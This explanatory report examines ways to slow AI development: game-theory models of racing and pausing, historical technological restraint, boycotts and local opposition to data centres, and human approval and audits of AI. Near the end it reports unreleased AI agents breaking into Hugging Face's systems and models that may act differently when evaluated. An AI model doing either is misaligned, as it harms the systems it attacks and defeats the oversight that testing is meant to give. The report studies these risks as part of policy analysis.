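Conitzer compares the second outcome to two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other is no safer for going without. It would still be odd for both to light candles if neither would do so when living alone, and Conitzer suggests that they might do it out of habit, because they had always burned smaller ones. Similarly, AI developers may expect one another to keep going because doing so used to be less dangerous.

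In an assurance game, trust matters more than punishment. If A builds, it gets −0.5 whatever B does. If A holds back, it gets 0 if B also holds back and −1.5 if B builds. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Raising A's confidence from 60% to 70% would change its decision, even if its view of AI stayed the same.

Conitzer expects the truth to lie between his two tables, because a second project probably adds some danger, but less than the first. The tables leave out any harm from being beaten by a rival, which is what Aschenbrenner fears most.

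### How bad a disaster has to be

Suppose two countries have agreed to pause, and winning the race would be worth 100 to either. Breaking the pause would raise a country's chance of winning by 0.6 and the chance of disaster by 0.1. The country's expected gain is 0.6 × 100 = 60. Its expected loss is 0.1 times the harm from a disaster, so it has more to gain than lose by breaking the pause unless that harm would be more than 600.

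If countries agreed to share the benefits of AI, they could halve the prize to 50, which would lower the expected gain to 30 and the bar to 300. But if the prize stayed at 100 and better safety techniques cut the added chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.05, the bar would double from 600 to 1,200. Partial progress on safety may therefore make a country more willing to break a pause.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a similar calculation into a model for the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first, while a careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller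 chance, *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If the cost is greater than that product, the countries are in an assurance game.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. If one country accelerates, its rivals can punish it by accelerating too, and this threat may hold an agreement together even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The threat works best when AGI still seems far off and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. However, developers earn money from each better model long before AGI, so a country that accelerates may profit at once. The threat is also useless if nobody notices the acceleration. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh,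 2026) reports the same problem in a model of two competing firms. The firms kept racing when the risk of disaster was low and did not race when it was high, but restraint was harder to sustain when abilities were hidden.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* adds the harm of being beaten. In its model, the winner gains *W*, the loser loses as much, and there is some probability that the winner loses control of its AI, which costs both sides *D*. Holding back together is stable once that probability exceeds

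**W / (W + D)**

If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety proposals quoted in the post, has a similar threshold and thinks an agreement can't work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10%. Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% or more.

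The formula leaves out the loser's loss because nobody loses the race while both sides hold back. But that loss still matters when a country is unsure about its rival. The worse it would be to lose, the more confident the country must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which players see coming second as infinitely bad, so they dismantle their safeguards and race however large the shared catastrophe would be. On that assumption, even a tiny doubt about the other side would be enough to start a race. Few governments treat any loss as infinite, though, and extinction would presumably be at least as bad for them as coming second.

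### From "Racing to the Precipice" to a moratorium

The best-known early model is "Racing to the Precipice" (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. In the model, several teams compete to build powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the probability that it avoids disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. A team with zero enmity is equally happy whoever wins, while a team with full enmity regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

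When everyone knows everyone's capability, the result is simple. The leader can afford to be only so careful before the second team does better by cutting corners and overtaking it, which happens when

**leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity**

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader has a 20% chance of avoiding disaster and an 80% chance of causing it. Halving the enmity raises the chance of avoiding disaster to 40%. Small leads and bitter rivalry are therefore dangerous, and letting teams know exactly how close their competitors are can be too.

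Players in this model cannot decide not to build, and disaster is never worse for them than defeat by a hated rival, so the model could hardly have shown that stopping is rational. Roussel and colleagues change both assumptions. In their model, two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses runs no such risk but advances more slowly.

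They use four variables:

- **Capability gap:** how far the Frontrunner is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage:** from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **Cost of losing control:** measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. It can be far greater than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty:** how unpredictable the result of the race is. When this is low, a small advantage in speed is nearly decisive.

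Their formulas give two thresholds for a pair of equally capable states. A mutual pause is stable above the lower one, and above the higher one a state would pause even if its rival raced.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Mutual pause is stable if losing control costs more than | A state pauses alone if losing control costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
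| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, a state that breaks a mutual pause raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. This is tempting if the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning. Both states then race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game (Trust), where each does best to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). A smaller prize or a less predictable race lowers both thresholds.

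If the states are unequal, the Frontrunner can also pause while the Laggard races to overtake it, an outcome called Subversion. In the top row, the cost needed to make the Laggard join a mutual pause rises from 1.6 towards 4.2 as the gap widens. The cost rises because the Laggard has little chance of winning by careful work, and in the model its haste endangers the world only if it wins. An American lead over China might therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less so.

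The exact numbers are not very reliable. In the model, one of the two states always wins, even when both pause, so a "pause" is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a halt. If a pause gave neither state anything, the threshold for a stable pause in the top row would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. Each state chooses once, knows how far ahead or behind it is, and acts as a single person, although real governments face elections and internal disputes. The race ends when one state succeeds, and no third state takes part. The researchers expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

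The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check the algebra, but their claim that the conditions for a moratorium may be getting closer also depends on evidence about politics and public opinion. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, along with opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. However, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a government can set up an institute to test AI without being willing to stop building it.

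### What people have stopped before

Models of this kind can show that restraint might be rational, but not that governments would manage it. Their record of restraint with other technologies is better than people often assume. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Edward Teller proposed a nuclear bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Engineers worked on nuclear-powered aircraft until risk and cost ended the projects. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, dropped a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved its money to more practical computing.

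Maas has since collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need study. He argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't. They also tend to assume, in hindsight, that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But people can also overestimate restraint. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries may explain most of it. Cases where nobody wanted the technology are weak evidence about AI, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to improve it.

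Human reproductive cloning is one of the clearest successes of restraint. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, although scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018. The restraint has lasted without a binding world treaty. Most people found the idea repellent, and the scientists had needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly, so the first children would have faced terrible risks. Countries also had little reason to race, because a rival that cloned a baby would not have gained a military or commercial advantage.

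Biological weapons offered more to a military, and the record is worse. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling these weapons, came into force in 1975 with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme through Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

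The United States has kept its side of this restraint for more than half a century, largely because it already had nuclear weapons and its generals saw little use for germ weapons. The Soviet Union broke the treaty, since it could hide its work among ordinary medicine, and it suffered no penalty for years. Rivals that distrust each other could break an AI agreement in the same way if nobody could inspect their laboratories.

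Supersonic airliners show how much a few countries can do with ordinary laws. In 1971 the US Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner, and in 1973 the government banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. Britain and France carried on with Concorde, which entered service in 1976. But people living under the flight paths objected to the sonic booms, the aircraft burned a lot of fuel, and it could serve few routes because it couldn't fly at supersonic speed over land. Only 14 Concordes flew for airlines, and no supersonic airliner has carried passengers since they retired in 2003.

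Restricting supersonic flight didn't require a treaty, because a country controls its own airspace and the United States was too large a market to lose. Law and cost kept supersonic aircraft off the market for decades, but people still knew how to build them, so the restraint could be reversed. In June 2025 Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, and American companies are developing new aircraft.

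Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, since a country without them may be at the mercy of one that has them. Even so, Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Some states relied on an ally's protection instead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, brought inspections. The fuel for a bomb is also difficult to make and fairly easy to track. North Korea, however, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

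This success was much more in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than in limiting their improvement. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building better missiles and warheads for decades, and had tens of thousands of warheads between them by the mid-1980s. The closest equivalent in AI would be rules that kept new countries and companies from reaching the frontier while the leaders kept improving their systems. Halting improvement would require the leaders to stop, and the nuclear record is much less encouraging about that.

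### Is AI too useful and too easy to hide?

Maas doubts that these cases mean restraint will be easy for AI. He thinks restraint was more likely in the past when a technology needed years of work with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled its development, or when the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were weak or absent for AI. Companies sell each new model within months, and several are at or near the frontier.

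Public dislike of AI, at least, has grown since he wrote in 2022. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Dislike alone did not stop nuclear weapons, but it gives politicians a reason to act that they lacked a few years ago.

The usefulness of AI is a serious obstacle to halting its improvement, but a greater obstacle to giving AI up. If improvement stopped, people could keep using existing systems and would lose only the benefits of later ones, though these may be very large and include new medicines. Drug regulation imposes similar losses, but drug companies do not usually believe that a foreign rival's product could give its country a decisive advantage in war.

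Frontier AI development is harder to hide than a biology laboratory. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips, which come from a few manufacturers, and data centres that draw as much power as a city. But AI companies also use such data centres to serve customers, so an outsider who can see the building can't easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model. Any agreement between states would have to consider whether inspectors could tell.

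Better algorithms would also make cheating easier over time. If efficiency kept improving 3x a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years, which could fit in an ordinary office building. At 1.5x a year, the slower rate that small models may have followed, it would need about 13,000 chips and still require a substantial data centre. So the pace of research during a halt largely determines how long anyone could expect to catch a violator by looking for its chips.

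## Refusal: declining to use, build or supply AI

People can refuse AI without an agreement between companies or countries. A customer can cancel a subscription, an engineer can resign, a publisher can block the programs that collect text for training, and a town can turn away a data centre. These refusals deprive developers of revenue, labour, data, and land or power. How much they slow AI depends on how many people refuse and how easily developers can replace what they lose.

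### Users

A user who gives up a chatbot can slow AI's improvement only through a chain of other people's decisions. The company earns less, its investors expect less growth, and it raises less money for chips and researchers. It then trains a smaller model, or the same model later. People with free accounts barely affect the company's earnings when they leave, and may save it money, since every answer costs money to compute.

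One example of refusal is QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI that young American activists started in January 2026 to protest against the company's ties to the Trump administration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a fund supporting Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. The campaign grew when OpenAI took a Pentagon contract after Anthropic had refused the government's terms. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026).

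KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports the organisers' claim that 2.5 million people had cancelled ChatGPT, pledged to stop using it or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost only about 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

The campaign also encouraged people to switch to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude (Dagens, *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT*, 2026). Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). The campaign may have encouraged companies to refuse some military work, but it probably did little to slow AI because it moved customers from one frontier developer to another.

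Even a boycott of every provider would cost the companies little if only American consumers joined. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of card payments in which 2.9% of consumers paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026. If the same share of the roughly 270 million American adults each paid $20 a month, the total would be about $1.9 billion a year. Even if some paid more, that would be very small compared with Anthropic's multi-year computing agreements of up to $517 billion.

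A boycott would also have to deter new customers. The same study estimates that each provider keeps only 20% to 45% of its paying consumers from one year to the next, so the companies already replace most of their subscribers every year.

### How large would a boycott have to be?

Businesses bring in much more money than consumers, and a few businesses bring in most of it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports that the top 1% of business customers provide 80% of business revenue at both companies, according to Ramp, a firm that handles other companies' spending. It also cites an estimate that businesses paying by usage provide about 80% of Anthropic's total revenue.

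We can make a rough estimate from these figures by treating the other 20% as consumer revenue. The last column of the table shows how long the company would take to regain the lost revenue if it kept growing 3.2x a year, as frontier companies' revenue did in 2024.

| Who leaves | Revenue lost | Time to regain it |
|---|---|---|
| All consumers | 20% | 2 months |
| All consumers and 99% of business customers | 36% | 5 months |
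| The top 1% of business customers | 64% | 11 months |

The last row is probably too favorable to the company, because much of its growth has come from those same customers. A boycott would therefore seriously hurt Anthropic only if many of the roughly 1,000 businesses that pay it over $1 million a year joined, which is unlikely. In August 2026, PYMNTS found that 80% of the financial firms it surveyed expected to spend more on AI over the next year, and none expected to spend less.

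Ordinary users would find it easier to stop. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) estimates how much Americans would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. The median was $11.40, but the mean was $124.50 because some people valued them very highly. The people who could most easily give up AI are probably not the ones developers most depend on for revenue.

Lost revenue is only part of a boycott's effect, because AI companies depend heavily on investors. Suppose a company earns $1 for every $3 it spends. If it loses a tenth of its revenue and its investors keep providing the same amount, it has to cut spending by only about 3%. But if the loss persuades investors to stop funding it, it has to cut spending by 70%. A boycott could matter far more by changing investors' expectations than by reducing sales. It could also fail completely if investors think the company will make a fortune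 from AGI.

Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, hopes that customers can slow AI by spending less on it. In *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down*, he suggests cutting back on subscriptions and tokens (the units of text that companies charge for), using open-weight models, and not using AI for frivolous things. He does not call for a boycott and doubts that one would succeed. But he thinks that if businesses economise while developers are spending more on data centres, valuations could fall and development could slow.

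Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that monthly AI spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Some businesses had made cheaper models the default for their staff. The price of a token had also fallen 41% since March, so developers needed to sell 69% more tokens to earn the same revenue. Ramp cautions that many engineers take August off and that spending in such a small group of firms varies a lot.

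Buying an older or cheaper model instead of the newest one may be the more practical form of refusal. The customer gives up little, but the reward for training the next model shrinks. Maya Mikhailov of Savvi AI says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most businesses don't use the most advanced models anyway. If she is right, the choices of the minority that do are especially important.

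### Researchers and engineers

When a researcher resigns, her employer loses only the work left undone until it replaces her, plus any difference between her work and her replacement's. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, takes three months to fill her post and hires someone 10% less productive. In the first year it loses about a third of one researcher's work, or 0.03% of the total. If she is one of the few people who know how to manage a very large training run, the loss could be much greater.

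A large group is harder to replace, because the laboratory soon runs out of equally good candidates and loses the people who could train newcomers. For example, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. But those employees could have kept building AI at Microsoft, whereas researchers who refused to build it anywhere would have to give up their careers and perhaps a fortune in shares.

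Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of OpenAI's best-known researchers, resigned in May 2024. They had led its team on controlling superintelligent AI, and Leike said that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and in September it released o1, its first reasoning model. Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded another AI company, so neither stopped working on AI. Anthropic was itself founded by people who had left OpenAI partly over safety, and their departure added a competitor at the frontier.

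Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the same spring and refused to promise not to criticise it, at the risk of losing his shares. The public dispute that followed led the company to release former employees from such promises. He then founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts many politicians and researchers have read. His departure has probably affected AI more by leaving him free to speak than by depriving OpenAI of his work.

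Employees have had more success changing how companies use AI. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract lapse, but the programme continued with other suppliers. *10 reasons to resist AI*, an essay from Waging Nonviolence, notes that the Pentagon now uses a version built by Palantir.

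Recent campaigns often have narrower aims. In November 2026, more than 540 Google employees signed a union petition asking the company not to cut off Search for schools that turn off its AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools*). They were defending other people's right to refuse AI, but did not stop working on it themselves.

As AI takes over more of their work, researchers may lose the power to slow its development by refusing to take part. METR found that people still made the most important contributions to training at Anthropic in October 2026, so a mass refusal could still do a lot of damage. It would do less if a laboratory could replace most of its staff with copies of its own models.

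### Authors and websites

Authors can keep their work away from AI developers, but only if they also keep it from many readers. Axios' *Revenge of the meat bags* reports that the novelist Robin Sloan now publishes some of his thoughts only on printed sheets. Most writers who need an audience can't do this, so they rely on asking developers not to collect what they put online.

After ChatGPT appeared, many websites began asking AI developers not to collect their text. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative examined C4, a large collection of web pages used for training. They found that in a single year websites had put about 5% of its text off limits to AI developers' crawlers, the programs that gather pages. Among the most important and best maintained sources, the share was about 28%. However, websites state these restrictions in a file that crawlers can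 ignore, and the restrictions don't affect copies that developers already have.

Developers can also pay publishers for their work. Waging Nonviolence reports that dozens of publications, including the Associated Press and The Wall Street Journal, have licensed their articles to AI companies. Refusing is even harder for book authors. In June 2025, an American judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books it had bought, but could not build a library from pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement was large for the authors but very small compared with Anthropic's computing agreements.

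Synthetic data, which AI systems produce themselves, can replace some of the data people withhold. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It works less well for last week's news or for what an experienced nurse knows about her patients. Models that learn repeatedly from their own output can get worse, although developers can largely avoid this by keeping the original human data in the training data. Withholding data may therefore have less effect on how fast AI improves overall than on which abilities improve.

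### Towns and states

Developers need data centres to train large models, and local governments can often block them. In February 2026, the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, rejected a small data centre less than two weeks after the proposal became public, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) recounts. The number of active opposition groups in the United States more than doubled, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026. In July, New York paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. By September, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed pauses or bans, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*.

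Texas seemed to go furthest. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, and stopped new approvals until the audit was finished (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The freeze affected more than 1,800 projects that had asked for 474 gigawatts, over five times the most the grid has ever supplied at once (Tom's Hardware, *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*). But the state's chief electricity regulator expected many of them never to come to Texas (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026).

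The order did not apply to data centres that were already connected or that produced their own power. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, a halt that could have stopped many of the self-powered ones. But an automated system kept approving some construction permits until the regulator shut it down in October. Two more buildings at a huge data centre in Abilene probably came online around 1 November, during the freeze.

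The regulator resumed reviewing permits on 16 November, weeks before ERCOT was due to report its audit results. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. The pause may return, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to stop approvals until the legislature passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

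Estimates of what this opposition has achieved differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in three months. But SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, found that local pauses and New York's order would probably delay only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that the firm expects 38 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2027. The delayed capacity is 6% of that, or about three weeks of construction.

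The two counts measure different things. Data Center Watch includes projects that councils rejected or residents held up without any general pause, and some of these might not have opened until after 2027. SemiAnalysis looked only at pauses and bans, and left out Texas's permit freeze. It found that most pauses block new applications but don't cancel existing permits. Some expire before a developer needs approval, and others don't cover the planned site. Michigan's 45 local pauses affect almost none of the planned capacity.

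Developers can also sue or build elsewhere. Hill County, Texas, dropped its one-year pause after two weeks when a developer sued it for $100 million. A reporter for The Economist guessed that local opposition would affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them. To halve the capacity opening in 2027, opponents would have to stop 19 gigawatts and keep it from moving to another state or country. That capacity is over eight times as much as SemiAnalysis thinks they have delayed.

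### Refusing when it changes nothing

Some people refuse because they don't want to take part in something they think is wrong, whether or not they can stop it. The Waging Nonviolence essay objects to harms that AI companies already cause, such as burning gas to power a data centre in a Black neighbourhood of Memphis and paying Kenyan workers $2 an hour to sort through vile text. If these practices are wrong, a person can have a reason not to take part even if AI never improves again.

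In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it, so more weapons may result. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because what he does himself matters to him in a way that other people's actions do not. Many researchers at AI companies could give the same reason for refusing to build AI. The reason is much weaker for someone who uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday, since she contributes far less to building AI.

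People who care only about results also have a reason to refuse. Suppose a company buys another batch of chips for every 100,000 subscribers it gains. One person who cancels will almost certainly change nothing, but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a whole batch. On average, cancelling therefore has the same effect as if the company bought slightly fewer chips for each person who left. Shelly Kagan has defended this kind of argument against buying meat. Mark Budolfson replied that real supply chains have so much slack that a single customer's chance of making a difference may be far smaller. AI companies also have plenty of slack because of the money they get from investors.

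The best objection to refusing is that it may make things worse. If everyone who worries about AI leaves the companies, people who worry less will run them. Allan Dafoe joined DeepMind hoping to influence its decisions. Whether this is a good reason to stay depends on how much influence a worried employee has, and Leike left OpenAI because he thought he had too little.

### Refusal as politics

Refusal could slow AI more by changing laws than by directly cutting off inputs. Scott Galloway, the marketing professor who inspired QuitGPT, hoped cancelled subscriptions would hurt the stock market and so put pressure on the president. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, told MIT Technology Review that a few cancellations rarely change a company's behavior, but enough people spending according to their political views can create pressure.

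Voters can act more directly by supporting legal limits on AI, and they can consistently do so while still using it. In an August 2026 Pew survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited, according to Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?*. The chief executive of a data company complained that people who oppose data centres use AI themselves. But someone who gives up a chatbot alone loses its benefits and hardly slows AI, while a law could restrain everyone at once.

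*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) gives a more radical reason to prefer politics. Pueyo argues that markets favour the firms that grow fastest, whatever their owners or managers want, so people would have to change the economic rules that reward growth.

Politicians have noticed the opposition to data centres. Abbott had welcomed AI companies to Texas before he ordered the freeze, which came three months before an election, as E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* points out. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data centres.

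Most local opponents of data centres want lower electricity bills, clean air, quiet and enough water, and many have no view on how capable AI should become. In July, a House of Representatives committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. If the bill becomes law, it could settle one of their main complaints and let companies that can afford the upgrades keep building.

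## Mediation: people, tests and rules between AI and its effects

People who keep using AI, or who let others build it, can still set conditions. An accountant can check each payment an AI system prepares, an inspector can test a new model for dangerous abilities, and a law can forbid a company from training a stronger model until it has better safeguards. These are examples of the three main forms of mediation: human approval of what AI does, outside inspection of developers, and requirements developers must meet before training or release.

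Human approval usually affects only how people use AI. Inspection slows improvement only if someone acts on the findings. Conditions on release also mainly affect use, though a company that can't sell a model has less money to develop the next one. Conditions on training affect improvement directly.

None of these does much unless somebody has the power to say no. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the action while stopping still makes a difference. Before a rocket launch, for example, every station reports, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. They write that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask questions, give warnings or publish reports, but can't stop anything. They also regard the power to stop an action as unproven until someone has used it or tested it in front of independent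 observers.

### Human approval when time is expensive

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment system, often ask for permission before they act. If an agent prepares to pay the wrong supplier and an accountant rejects the payment, the mistake does almost no harm. The agent is still as capable as before, so this kind of approval does not slow AI's improvement.

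AI research is the exception. If a laboratory's staff have to approve every experiment an AI system proposes, the laboratory can't run experiments faster than they can read the proposals. Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to a list of complaints about the company that thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. People still supervise this work, but they don't direct each step.

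As AI gets faster, requiring human approval slows its work by a larger factor. Suppose an agent needs 10 seconds for each step of a task and a person needs 20 seconds to check it. Approving every step makes the task take three times as long. If a later agent needs only one second for each step and the person is no quicker, approval makes the task take 21 times as long. A firm that checked only one step in 20 would then finish in about a tenth of the time needed by a rival that checked every step.

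Competing firms therefore have a growing reason to require human approval for fewer of their agents' actions. There is little direct evidence on how many have done so because of competition, but people do require approval less often as they get used to agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had probably stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention.

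People can also keep approving decisions without really checking them. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, and a 2006 review found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often sensible, but a doctor who has clicked past a hundred false alarms may miss a real one. Competition had little to do with this, and a tired employee at a firm with no rivals could also approve everything.

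Competition does not always erode approval, either. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that nobody may punish them for it. Toyota kept this practice in a highly competitive industry because faulty cars cost it more than stoppages. Airlines also compete hard, but large passenger jets still have two pilots because regulators require them, so no airline can save money by flying with one. Approval is most likely to erode where mistakes mainly hurt outsiders and no law makes every competitor accept the same delay.

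Some processes move too fast for people to approve each step. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by a preset amount, so nobody has to decide during a panic. A company could similarly set an agent to stop once it had spent $1,000 or tried to reach a computer outside its assigned network. For AI development, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If build times kept falling and checking times did not, outsiders could see that human control was weakening before an accident happened.

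### Inspecting developers

Inspecting a model only when a company releases it may be too late. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the models involved were unreleased, so even perfect rules on release would not have prevented the attack. They want the law to cover how companies run experiments.

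Three of the five principles that Amodei proposed for American legislation on 30 November would let outsiders see more of this work. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. A government agency or licensed private testers would examine the models, and the authorities could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

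Third, outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei first suggested this in September. Ordinary testers examine only the finished products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants embedded evaluators to examine how a company trains its models as well, and to check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow.

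thezvi supports all three ideas but doubts that they have teeth. A company that wanted to could write a risk report that met every formal requirement and revealed very little. He says that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that the legal version contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. An auditor could honestly certify that a company had followed a document like this.

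A company can also influence who audits it. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer. It also proposed a system for rating and assigning them, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. But a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the money did not affect the evaluators' independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen worked under a similar assumption, that auditors could stay independent of the companies that paid them. It earned $52 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and consulting, and approved accounts that hid the company's debts.

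Even an honest audit can be wrong if a model behaves differently when tested. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them, and expects current methods of auditing their behaviour to get worse. This is one reason to monitor training, since evaluators who see only the finished model have to rely on such tests.

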